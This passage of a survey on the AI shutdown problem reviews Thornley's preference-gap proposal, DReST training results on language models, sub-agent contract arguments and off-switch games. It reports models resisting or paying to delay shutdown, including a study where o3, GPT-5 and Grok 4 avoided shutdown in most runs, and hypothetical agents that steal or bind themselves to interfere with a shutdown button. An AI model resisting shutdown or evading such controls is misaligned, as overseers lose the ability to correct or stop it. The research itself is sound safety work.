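Compared with the ordinary reward, DReST lowered the rate by 5 to 20 percentage points on the main test and by 17 to 27 points on the low-gain test. This is encouraging because none of the training prompts involved uncertain shutdown times or paying to change them. But the DReST models still paid in 66% to 93% of their answers on the main test, where a neutral agent would never pay.

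Cullen and colleagues ran control tests of 200 prompts each to check whether DReST had simply made the models more erratic. The table shows how often the models changed the odds of shutdown, as a range across the four models.

| Effect of changing the odds | Neutral choice | Ordinary reward | DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later shutdown likelier, better score at some length and worse at none | change them | 99–100% | 95–100% |
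| Worse score at each length and a lower expected score | leave them | 2–6% | 3–8% |
| Earlier shutdown likelier, at a cost | leave them | 0.1–1.4% | 0.1–2.4% |
| Earlier shutdown likelier, with better scores | change them | 99–100% | 92–98% |

In a further control, changing the odds cost nothing, so Neutrality favours neither choice. In the other four controls, the DReST models made slightly more mistakes, but far too few to explain why they paid less often. Random choices would also push the rates towards 50%, whereas Qwen3-14B's rate on the low-gain test fell below that, from 62% before training to 45%. Making the untrained Qwen model pick its words more randomly barely changed how often it paid. This comparison is weaker than the others, however, because no setting made that model as random about shutdown times as DReST did.

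Even so, the way the models paid doesn't look much like a preference gap. A neutral agent doesn't care how much paying would raise its expected score. The DReST models, like the others, paid less often when the gain was small, and the training also had a larger effect in those cases. A model with complete preferences would behave in much the same way if it had come to care somewhat less about its expected score.

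The results also count against the principle that an agent won't pay to change the odds between options when it has no preference between them. When free to choose, gpt-oss-20b picked between lengths almost as randomly as a fair coin, yet it paid to change the odds in 75% of its answers. Granite 4.2 8B had the lowest neutrality score of the four models and paid least often, so a high neutrality score is not a reliable sign that a model won't pay. Thornley expects advanced agents to follow the principle because breaking it is wasteful, and these models are fairly small. More capable ones might do better, but developers would have to test that before relying on DReST to prevent resistance to shutdown.

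### Thorstad's objections and possible replies

Thorstad questions whether POST is needed and raises concerns about its drawbacks. The first objection is that an agent might prefer to keep running until a person asks it to shut down, just as a dog that wants to eat something foul in the street may prefer to drop it once its owner says so. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that respects human wishes would also care whether it had obeyed. Such an agent violates Thornley's assumption that tampering with the shutdown button doesn't matter in itself.

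One reply is that POST is meant for agents that do not care about human wishes. An agent that wants only paperclips has no reason to obey a request to stop, though it may learn from the request that someone is about to press the button. Thorstad anticipates this reply and answers that it needs further argument. Developers may fail to make agents that always do what we want, but it doesn't follow that those agents would ignore an emphatic warning and cause a catastrophe.

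Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence of resistance weak. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When told to allow shutdown, o3 avoided it in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in 0%, but Grok 4 still did so in 72%. Another team found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when told exactly how to comply, which suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. But these models date from 2025 and their task was harmless, so the study can't show how a more capable agent would behave with more at stake.

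The objection that DReST agents give up coins they could have collected is harder to answer. Suppose a run lasts two steps, and pressing a button extends it to five, letting the agent collect far more coins. A DReST agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. Its usefulness score remains perfect because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad compares this to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be richer for it whether or not he goes to jail. The man overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely.

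The same loss occurs on a smaller scale in the legal summary, where a neutral model leaves its user with an expected score of 5.10 when 5.50 was available. The user could avoid the loss by giving the model more time, but only if they knew that more time would help. A neutral agent won't give anything up to get that time on its own.

Thornley had already replied to part of this objection in 2025, arguing that neutral agents can still make long-term investments. Under some further conditions, they maximise expected utility while treating the chances of each shutdown time as fixed. Suppose an agent can take $1 now or wait for $3, which it gets only if it is still running later. If it gives short and long runs equal weight, it waits. So Thorstad's coin-tossing example overstates the problem for agents in the wider world, where shutdown times are uncertain and agents would not choose between run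 lengths at random.

Thornley concedes that neutral agents can be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. If it is honest, it has a 99% chance of running long enough to earn another $100, but if it steals, that chance falls to 1%. Stealing earns $1 more whether the run is short or long, so a neutral agent steals. It then earns $3 on average, whereas honest work would have earned $100.

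Thornley answers that the agent won't resist being shut down, so people can retrain it to dislike stealing. If the retrained agent places no value on what it would gain by theft, it prefers honest work at both lengths and chooses it. The harm can then be corrected, as long as someone notices the theft and the agent has done nothing irreversible in the meantime.

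## Agents made of sub-agents that must all agree to a change

Thornley's agents get their preference gaps from training, but an agent can also have gaps because of how its parts reach decisions. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth describes an agent made of several sub-agents, each with its own utility function, that leaves its current state only if none of them objects. Wentworth later argued, with David Lorell, that such an agent has a reason to remove its gaps. If they are right, a capable agent might stop satisfying POST (having no preference about when it is shut down).

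### Staying put by veto

Suppose an agent has two sub-agents, each of which vetoes any change that lowers its own utility. The notation (3,1) means a state that the first sub-agent values at 3 and the second at 1.

| Current state | Offered (2,2) | Offered (3,1) | Offered (1,3) | Offered (3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | moves | moves | moves | moves |
| (2,2) | – | stays | stays | moves |
| (3,1) | stays | – | stays | moves |
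| (1,3) | stays | stays | – | moves |

From (2,2), the second sub-agent vetoes (3,1) and the first vetoes (1,3), but both accept (3,3). So the agent shows inertia, and where it ends up depends on where it starts and the order of offers. An agent at (1,1) that is offered (3,1) first will take it and then refuse (1,3). With the offers reversed, it would end at (1,3).

Bewley's rule, which keeps the status quo unless something is better on every view, works in nearly the same way. The shopkeeper acts like a pair of sub-agents, one of whom puts the chance of rain at 0.4 and the other at 0.6. The first values the rain bet at −0.80 and the second values it at 2.80. Both value no bet at 0, so the first vetoes the bet.

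Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The renter needs two sub-agents. One ranks the near flat first, then the expensive one, then the light one. The other ranks the light flat first, then the near one, then the expensive one. They agree only that the near flat is better than the expensive one, which is the renter's only preference.

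The model is so general that an agent can fit it without really having sub-agents. Wentworth gets inertia from gaps in the agent's preferences only by interpreting a missing preference as a preference for staying put. This is a separate assumption, as it is in Bewley's theory.

The model can also explain choices that look inconsistent from outside. Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. An observer who recorded only the cities would see a violation of the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). The violation disappears if reaching New York from Washington and reaching it from Philadelphia count as different states. Financial markets have a hidden state of this kind, because what a market does next depends on how wealth is spread among its traders, which prices don't show.

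A veto also makes the choice of default important. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell sketch an AI with two sub-agents, one that plans as if the shutdown button will stay unpressed and one that plans as if someone will press it. If either objects to an action, the AI takes a default action instead. Doing nothing could make the AI useless as a default, even though it seems the safest one, because the second sub-agent might be satisfied with it and veto everything else. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* describes an attempt to have two sub-agents settle their differences with a standard bargaining formula, which did not produce an agent that accepts correction.

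### How a contract closes the gap

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent whose sub-agents hold vetoes does waste something, although Wentworth's first essay held that it need not. In their example, John and David have to share a pizza, and they value the toppings as follows.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
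| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David start with one pizza and get a few random offers to swap it for another. Either of them can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of those two. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract. John would give up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David would give up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair would then rank every topping against every other, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

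This deal would be bad for David if it replaced a lot of anchovy with pepperoni and only a little mushroom with anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let each person give up the veto only with some probability, and a random draw decides the outcome when the pair signs. They choose the probabilities so that the pair can expect to eat as much anchovy as before.

Suppose the pair starts with mushroom on 9 of 36 evenings and with anchovy on the other 27. Each evening the pair gets one offer, equally likely to be mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni. The table shows the average results for these invented frequencies.

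| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 27 | 3 | 93 | 48 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 3 | 21 | 12 | 90 | 63 |
| John gives up the veto, David does so with probability 1/3 | 3 | 27 | 6 | 96 | 51 |

If both people give up their vetoes for certain, nine evenings switch from anchovy to pepperoni and only three from mushroom to anchovy, so David loses 3 points. If David instead gives up his veto with probability 1/3, each switch happens on three evenings on average. The number of anchovy evenings then stays the same, three mushroom evenings in effect become pepperoni evenings, and both people gain 3 points.

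If the draw removes David's veto, the pair has a complete ranking. If David keeps his veto, the pair still won't swap anchovy and pepperoni in either direction, but it now ranks both above mushroom, so every other topping is either better than both or worse than both. The pair then behaves like an agent that finds anchovy and pepperoni equally good and doesn't trade one for the other.

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences "strongly incomplete" when an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Experimenters look for this pattern when they add a small bonus to an option. Wentworth and Lorell argue that any agent with this pattern can gain from a contract, and that an agent without it already acts as if maximising utility. If they are right, a capable agent would want to remove the gaps in its preferences that an observer could detect.

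They acknowledge three weak points. The sub-agents ignore future offers when they trade but think ahead when they sign the contract, which is odd unless a designer or a training process sets the agent's preferences in advance. The sub-agents also need similar beliefs about which offers will come, or there may be no probabilities that both would accept. Some trades may also never be possible. For example, if nobody ever offers pepperoni to a pair holding anchovy, David has nothing to give John in return.

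### Avoiding the loss without a contract

In the discussion under *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the waste comes from the veto rule, not from the gaps in the agent's preferences. The agent could instead follow what Thornley calls the Caprice Rule. An agent following this rule rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result at least as good for every sub-agent and better for at least one, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

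Suppose the pair has a mushroom pizza and knows it can swap the mushroom for anchovy and then the anchovy for pepperoni. Both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the rule forbids keeping the mushroom pizza. The pair takes the anchovy and may then stop or go on to pepperoni. Either way, it avoids being left with mushroom, and it still has a gap in its preferences between anchovy and pepperoni.

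Wentworth objected that real agents don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that they can use probabilities. If the chance of a later pepperoni offer is r, a plan to take the anchovy and then the pepperoni if it is offered is worth 3 − r to David and 1 + 2r to John. Keeping the mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John. When r is at least 1/2, the plan is better for David and at least as good for John, so the pair should not keep the mushroom. When r is lower, John expects to do worse under the plan, so keeping the mushroom isn't a foreseeable mistake.

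An agent that cannot foresee later offers at all may miss a better pizza, but it never finds out, so it has no reason to change its preferences. In the remaining case, a far-sighted training process shapes a short-sighted agent, and Thornley accepts that this might push the agent towards complete preferences.

Sami Petersen (2023) developed this line of reply into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. They concern a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which applies to a decision tree, a diagram of the choices and chance events an agent may face. At each point in the tree, the agent may follow a plan that passes two tests:

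- The plan is acceptable now. To check this, the agent discards every plan that is strictly worse than another available plan, then every plan that is exactly as good as a discarded one, and so on.
- The plan was not already unacceptable at an earlier point where another plan that is acceptable now was acceptable too.

The renter could swap the near flat for the light one and then the light one for the dear one. Once she has the light flat, she can't rank it against the dear one, so both pass the first test. But the dear flat was unacceptable at the start because it was worse than the near flat, while the light flat was acceptable. So she keeps the light flat and avoids paying £10 a month more for nothing.

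Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with something worse than another result it could have foreseen and obtained. Its preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. The result also holds under uncertainty if the agent's preferences are stable and it plans by working backwards from the end of the decision tree. If the agent instead makes a new plan at every step, the result also requires that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. These results refute Wentworth and Lorell's general claim that an agent can avoid such losses only by maximising utility.

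### Trammelling

Once the renter has swapped the near flat for the light one, she will always refuse the expensive flat, even though she has a preferential gap between it and the light one. She acts as if she preferred the light flat. Petersen uses "trammelling" for the way past or planned choices can make an agent act as if its preferences were complete. If trammelling went far enough, the agent would still have preferential gaps, but they would not affect its behaviour.

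Petersen argues that the renter's case is harmless if she knew about all three flats from the start. She was free to end up with the near flat or the light one, and the expensive one was never acceptable. Petersen compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will go, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary.

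Petersen does count it as trammelling if the dear flat comes as a surprise. Suppose the renter takes the light flat, thinking her search is over, and only then hears of the dear one. She has to keep the light flat to avoid ending up with a flat worse than the near one she turned down, although her original choice did not settle how she would treat the dear one.

Petersen proves a limit on trammelling when an agent faces choices it did not foresee. Suppose the agent's options fall into classes, and it can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The agent can then always choose freely among the best options of the different classes, however many new choices appear. An agent that satisfied POST and ranked all trajectories of the same length would have one class for each length, so it would never have to favour the best long trajectory over the best short one.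 The proof does not cover decision trees that contain chance events.

Wentworth replied that the agent's actions matter for shutdown, not the options it had at the start. An agent might choose freely between a plan in which someone presses the button and one in which nobody does, and then defend its plan against the people in charge. On this view, Petersen's rule just moves all the trammelling to the beginning. Petersen agreed that the rule isn't enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and said the other conditions in Thornley's proposal have to do that.

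### Whether trammelling brings back resistance to shutdown

Wentworth has applied the contracting argument to the shutdown button. An agent could shut itself down in some runs that would otherwise be long but unproductive, and prevent shutdown in some that look promising. If it did both equally often, the share of long runs would stay the same while their quality rose. But the people in charge would lose control of the button, since the agent would sometimes press it when they wanted the agent running and block it when they wanted the agent off.

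Thornley answers that resisting shutdown takes resources, so the agent already strictly prefers not to resist. This answer relies on Timestep Dominance, a principle from an earlier version of Thornley's proposal. Like Neutrality, it makes an agent prefer one option to another if it expects the first to do at least as well at every shutdown time and better at one or more. In Thornley's example, the agent can leave the button alone or use resources to block it.

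| Choice | Early shutdown | Later shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 90% chance, utility 1 | 10% chance, utility 3 |
| Block the button | 10% chance, utility 0 | 90% chance, utility 2 |

Blocking has the higher expected utility, 1.8 against 1.2, but it is worse at both shutdown times, so the agent prefers to leave the button alone. Thornley argues that trammelling can turn a gap into a strict preference but cannot reverse a strict preference the agent already has. Trammelling might cause trouble by making the agent prefer a later shutdown with utility 2 to an early one with utility 1, but only if the agent first faced a choice between those two outcomes as certainties, and a competent agent is never certain when it will be shut down.

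This answer works for one situation at a time, but a contract can cover several. Suppose the fact-finding agent is about to be sent to an archive or a laboratory, with equal chances. If it leaves the button alone, half of its runs in each place will be short. For half a fact, it can make whichever length it wants 90% likely. (The figures are invented.)

| Place | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
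| Archive | 1 fact | 5 facts |
| Laboratory | 3 facts | 3 facts |

Once the agent is in the archive, paying for a long run leaves it with half a fact less, whether the run turns out long or short. The same is true of paying for a short run in the laboratory. Under Timestep Dominance, the agent should not pay in either case. We can now compare two complete plans before the agent knows where it is going.

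| Plan | Share of long runs | Average in short runs | Average in long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never interfere | 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Pay for long runs in the archive and short runs in the laboratory | 50% | 2.3 | 4.3 |

The plan to interfere does better at both lengths, because it moves the long runs to the place where they are most productive and the short runs to the place where they lose least. If the agent applies Timestep Dominance to whole plans, it should prefer to interfere. So it can prefer in advance to do something it would prefer not to do in either place.

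Thornley's answer therefore requires the agent to judge each choice in the situation it is in, and to be unable to bind itself beforehand. The theorem behind the proposal similarly assumes that the agent plans by predicting what it will later choose. If such an agent can't bind itself, it predicts that it will leave the button alone in both places, and does so. Thorstad notes that some authors reject this way of planning as a principle for making choices over time.

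Wentworth and Lorell must assume the opposite, that the agent can bind itself or that training binds it. They must also assume that situations vary enough for the gains from a contract to outweigh what the agent loses by interfering. Petersen's theorems don't settle the matter, because they assume that the agent's preferences between plans stay the same as it moves through the tree, and in this example they change. At the time of the discussion, Petersen also hadn't yet worked out exactly how an agent that followed both Dynamic Strong Maximality and Thornley's other conditions would behave.

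Training with DReST should not produce this contract. DReST compares each run only with others of the same length in the same environment, so a long run in the archive counts for no more than a short one. Giving up half a fact to change the length therefore only lowers the reward. An agent that could later commit itself to a plan, or rewrite its own preferences, would no longer have this protection.

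## Which signatures a shutdownable agent should and should not show

An agent with a preference gap between stopping early and stopping late might respond to that choice by keeping the default, giving something up to postpone the decision, declining to decide, or picking at random. Thornley treats random choice as the sign of a missing preference, and notes that one could instead define a missing preference as sticking with whatever one already has. The definition matters for shutdown because the agent may already be running, in which case sticking with what it has could mean continuing to run.

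### One agent under two defaults

Suppose a research agent cannot rank stopping at 6 p.m. against running until midnight, and follows Bewley's rule of keeping the default unless an alternative is better on every view. Staff set a timer to cut the agent's power at 6 p.m. The agent could move the timer to midnight, but it leaves the timer alone because it doesn't prefer midnight. It would do the same if staff had chosen four o'clock or ten.

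On Tuesday there is no timer. At six, someone asks the agent to save its work and exit. If the agent does nothing, it runs until the server restarts at midnight. It doesn't prefer stopping at six, so it keeps running. Its preferences and its rule are the same on both days, and it makes no effort to resist, but on Tuesday it ignores a request to stop. The table compares this agent with three others.

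| Agent | Monday: stops at six unless it moves the timer | Tuesday: runs until midnight unless it exits |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers to keep running | moves the timer | keeps running |
| Has a gap and keeps the default | leaves the timer | keeps running |
| Has a gap and picks at random | moves the timer half the time | exits half the time |
| Prefers to obey | leaves the timer | exits |

A developer who tested only with timers could not tell the second agent from the fourth.

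Neutrality doesn't ensure that an agent will shut down when asked. A neutral agent won't spend resources to make any shutdown time more likely, including an earlier one, and saving its work and exiting takes effort that it could have spent on its task. The essay *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* likewise describes the gap in the agent's preferences as an unwillingness to spend resources on switching, in either direction, between outcomes where someone presses the button and outcomes where nobody does.

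In Thornley's setup, pressing the button sends a signal that shuts the agent down at once, so the agent doesn't have to act. This requires a working button. If Monday's timer broke at five, the default would change from stopping to running, and neither inertia nor Neutrality would give the agent a reason to repair it. Thornley expects that developers would have to train agents to repair the button as a separate goal, but thinks POST would make this easier. Suppose a repair requires connecting ten wires, and training has left the agent satisfied with nine. An agent that wants a long run has a reason to leave the tenth wire unconnected, because the button then stays broken, but an agent with no preference about when it is shut down doesn't have that reason.

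Another solution is to make the request itself change the default. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues, does this in a formal model. The model's status quo includes the human's current instruction about shutdown, so once the human has ordered a shutdown, doing nothing means shutting down. An agent with inertia would then comply on Tuesday. The model assumes that the order changes the default, but on a real machine someone has to arrange this, for example by having separate software stop the agent when the message arrives.

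The robot in this model, however, prefers to obey, so it does not depend on inertia. Benavoli and colleagues have it rank plans first by whether they obey the order and then by how well they do the task, so it would exit on Tuesday. They do not use a bonus for obeying because no finite bonus would outweigh the possible gains from every possible number of tasks, and with an infinite bonus the robot couldn't tell a good obedient plan from a bad one.

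It would do so because of a strict preference, so preference gaps don't help make it safe. Instilling that preference may be difficult. Benavoli and colleagues warn that if a robot learns from people's choices without knowing whether they had ordered a shutdown, it will learn whichever choice was more common. If people usually wanted it to stay on, it will try to stay on even after an order to shut down. Thornley offers POST as protection against such failures.

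As Thorstad argues, the request alone might make an agent exit if it cares about people's wishes. But if the agent satisfied POST and cared only about its task, nothing it learned from the message could make it prefer one shutdown time to another.

In ordinary work, inertia prevents needless changes but also some good ones. An agent that maintains a payroll system would keep a working method unless the replacement was better on every view. That is sensible if someone chose the method deliberately and a change would be hard to undo, but wasteful if the method is there by accident and the replacement is much faster but slightly harder to read.

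### Deciding later and stopping later

An agent can give something up to delay a choice or to delay being shut down, and the two look similar to an observer. Suppose the research agent must analyse one of two datasets, and knows that one is corrupted but not which. It gains 2 points for picking the sound one and loses 2 for picking the corrupted one. It can keep both options open while a colleague checks the data, but this takes 1 point's worth of work.

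If the agent will stop at midnight whatever it does, it gains 1 point on average by waiting for the check, so a useful agent should wait. POST allows this because both plans have the same length. If the check revealed nothing, waiting would lose the agent a point without reducing staff's control over when it stopped.

Now suppose staff tend to leave the agent running while it has a decision to make. If it commits now, it has an 80% chance of stopping at six and a 20% chance of stopping at midnight. If it waits, those chances are reversed. Committing now gives an average score of 5 if it stops at six and 9 if it stops at midnight, so its expected score is 5.8. The table shows what waiting gives. (All the figures are invented.)

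| When the check arrives | Score if it stops at six | Score if it stops at midnight | Expected score | Neutral choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five o'clock | 6 | 10 | 9.2 | wait |
| Eight o'clock | 4 | 10 | 8.8 | either |
| Never | 4 | 8 | 7.2 | commit now |

An agent that maximises its expected score waits in all three cases. If the check never arrives, the agent gives up a point only to run longer, which violates Neutrality. If the check arrives at five, waiting improves the work at both shutdown times, so a neutral agent also waits, and the longer run is a side effect. If the check arrives at eight, the agent waits for both better work and a longer run. Waiting is worse if the agent stops at six and better if it stops at midnight, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice.

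The agent's choice in that case depends on its other principles. In an early version of the proposal, Thornley suggested that the agent could discard the options that Timestep Dominance rules out, then maximise its expected score among those left. The longer run would then count after all. Suppose the eight o'clock check adds only 1.1 points. Waiting then gives 4 at six and 9.1 at midnight, and raises the expected score from 5.8 to about 8.1. A net benefit of a tenth of a point at midnight would be enough for the agent to give up points for a probable six more hours of running.

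Thornley's later version, in which the agent treats the probability of each shutdown time as fixed, is safer. If the agent gives the two times equal weight, committing is worth 7 and waiting is worth 6.55, so it commits.

A tester can separate the motives by removing them one at a time. If an agent still gives something up to wait when its shutdown time is fixed, it probably wants the information. If it still does so when nobody is checking the data, it probably wants more time before shutdown.

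Postponement is more troubling when the agent's gap is about when to shut down. Suppose its rule is to keep its options open whenever it is in doubt. Stopping now rules out every later shutdown time, while running on rules out only the present one. The agent would therefore keep running, and it would have the same reason to do so each time it reconsidered. Giving something up to postpone the choice would amount to resisting shutdown. This follows from the rule, but none of the experiments described here has tested it on an artificial agent.

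### Stopping, or asking someone, when no plan is best

An agent that satisfied POST would be almost useless if it followed Gerasimou's rule of taking an option only if it is best. Whenever a menu contained plans of different lengths, the agent would have a preferential gap between them, so no plan would be best and it would take none.

Applying the rule only to plans of the same length is less drastic, but would still leave many long tasks unfinished. If an agent had gaps in 3% of comparisons, about the rate in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, and stopped at the first one, it would finish a task with 50 independent choices about 22% of the time. An agent that asked a person about each gap would finish after one or two questions on average. An agent that took an undominated option would also finish, without asking anything or taking an option it ranked below another.

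Stopping can also be dangerous. Benavoli and colleagues point out that shutting down an aeroplane's autopilot is acceptable because a qualified pilot can take over. An agent that stopped halfway through moving a hospital's records might do more harm than one that finished the job using either of two methods it couldn't rank.

Benavoli and colleagues study asking by adapting the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it may not have full information about them. It can carry out a new plan, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off.

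One of their examples is an assistant that helps a retailer with refunds. Suppose the retailer refunds faulty goods at once, and the assistant considers asking customers to return them first. The table shows how much the retailer can expect to gain if the change is worth either +10 or −6 to the manager. (These figures are also invented.)

| What the assistant believes | Do nothing | Make the change | Ask a manager who never errs | Ask a manager who errs 40% of the time |
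|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 and −6 are equally likely | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| The change is worth +10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

These figures fit Benavoli and colleagues' proofs. An uncertain robot should always defer to a rational human, but whether it should defer to an error-prone one depends on the case. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring, so even a small penalty for communicating makes it act alone. In 1,000 simulations, robots that used a single best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred.

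The assistant gains 3 points by asking a perfect manager because, as with waiting for news, it learns something useful before choosing. An assistant with a complete ranking may therefore still ask because it is unsure what the manager wants, so asking is weak evidence of a preference gap.

It is also an unreliable basis for accepting shutdown. As the assistant learns what the manager wants, it has less to gain by asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two more reasons an agent might not defer: it might not value learning, or it might not be certain to learn what people want. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* adds that an agent with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when it is helping a perfectly rational human. For instance, the assistant might have seen records that the manager would need to judge the plan correctly. Letting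 the two communicate a limited amount can even make the agent defer less.

The manager may have preference gaps too. Suppose she cares about both money and goodwill, and can't rank a change that increases one but reduces the other. If she has to answer yes or no, she may answer differently on different days, and the assistant will conclude that she makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues show that an assistant certain of its own estimate will then never ask her.

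Their remedy is to let her say that she can't compare the options. If she is rational, no other choice is then strictly better for the assistant than deferring to her. But the assistant might still act without asking, because it may be unable to rank acting alone against deferring. Benavoli and colleagues say that an assistant in this position takes no action, and they assume that the human also keeps the status quo unless the new plan is better. In that case, inertia stops the assistant from acting alone. Asking her is still worthwhile if the choice is hers to make, but it won't reveal which option is better.

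Benavoli and colleagues remove this dependence on the human's judgement for shutdown orders. Their robot puts obedience first, and they assume that people may err about the task but not about whether they want a shutdown. The robot can then consider the manager unreliable about refunds and still stop when she tells it to. This division seems sensible, because a confident agent would otherwise have the least reason to defer to the people it thought most mistaken.

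An agent could also ask people when it should stop. That gives them control, as long as the agent doesn't put off stopping while it waits for a reply. For example, if it is due to stop at six and nobody has answered by then, it should stop.

### Where random choice helps

Thornley wants agents to choose at random only in particular cases. In the proposed training, a pop-up might offer to delay shutdown by ten timesteps without the agent giving anything up. The agent should sometimes accept and sometimes decline, which would indicate that it has no preference between the two lengths of time before shutdown. Another pop-up might offer to make early shutdown less likely if the agent spends ten seconds on it. The agent should always decline this offer, because answering at random would mean spending those ten seconds about half the time. The language models trained with DReST learned to choose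 randomly between lengths much better than they learned not to give something up for more time.

Thornley also notes that an agent without preferences between plans of the same length would choose randomly among them and be useless. Given two analyses that take equally long, it would deliver the worse one half the time. Choosing at random does no harm if neither the agent nor its user prefers one plan to the other.

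Random choice alone would not make the research agent accept shutdown. If moving Monday's timer had no downside for the agent, an agent trained to choose randomly might move it on half of evenings, which is worse than inertia. On Tuesday, if exiting had no downside, it would do better than an inert agent but would still ignore half the requests. Thornley answers that people can ensure that changing the shutdown time always has some downside for the agent, so that a neutral agent would leave the timer alone. This solves the problem on Monday, but on Tuesday it gives the agent a reason not to exit.

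The randomness may also be superficial. A neural network computes a probability for each answer, and a separate step then draws one. Thornley acknowledges that this might make people doubt whether random choice indicates a lack of preference. In practice, operators can often set that last step to always pick the most likely answer. An agent that chose the longer run 51% of the time would then choose it every time, so by Thornley's definition it would have gained a preference although its network had not changed. Developers should therefore test agents with the settings used in deployment.

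Of the recommendations in the table below, Thornley argues for those on random choice and on giving something up to stop later. The rest are inferences from the examples above.

| Signature | What it would show | Main rival explanation | For shutdown times | For ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the default | A gap, if the agent leaves the default only for something it strictly prefers | Habit, or a preference for the default | Good if the default is the time people set, bad if the agent must act in order to stop | Good if a person chose the default and changes are hard to undo |
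| Paying to commit later | A gap the agent hopes to close | Expecting useful news | Bad, because the agent keeps running while it waits | Good if the agent will learn enough and waiting doesn't lengthen the run |
| Paying to stop later | A preference for longer runs, not a gap | Waiting for news that happens to take time | Bad | Not applicable |
| Taking nothing when no plan is best | A gap between the plans | Poor options, overload or trained refusal | Bad, because the agent either does no work or is left running | Rarely good, and only where stopping is safe |
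| Handing the choice to a person | A gap, but only weakly | Uncertainty about what the person wants | Good if the agent stops on time when nobody answers | Good if the stakes justify the interruption |
| Choosing at random | A gap, if small improvements don't end the randomness | Indifference or hedging | Good in training when changing the time is free, bad when it costs something | Harmless between plans that neither agent nor user ranks, bad between better and worse ones |
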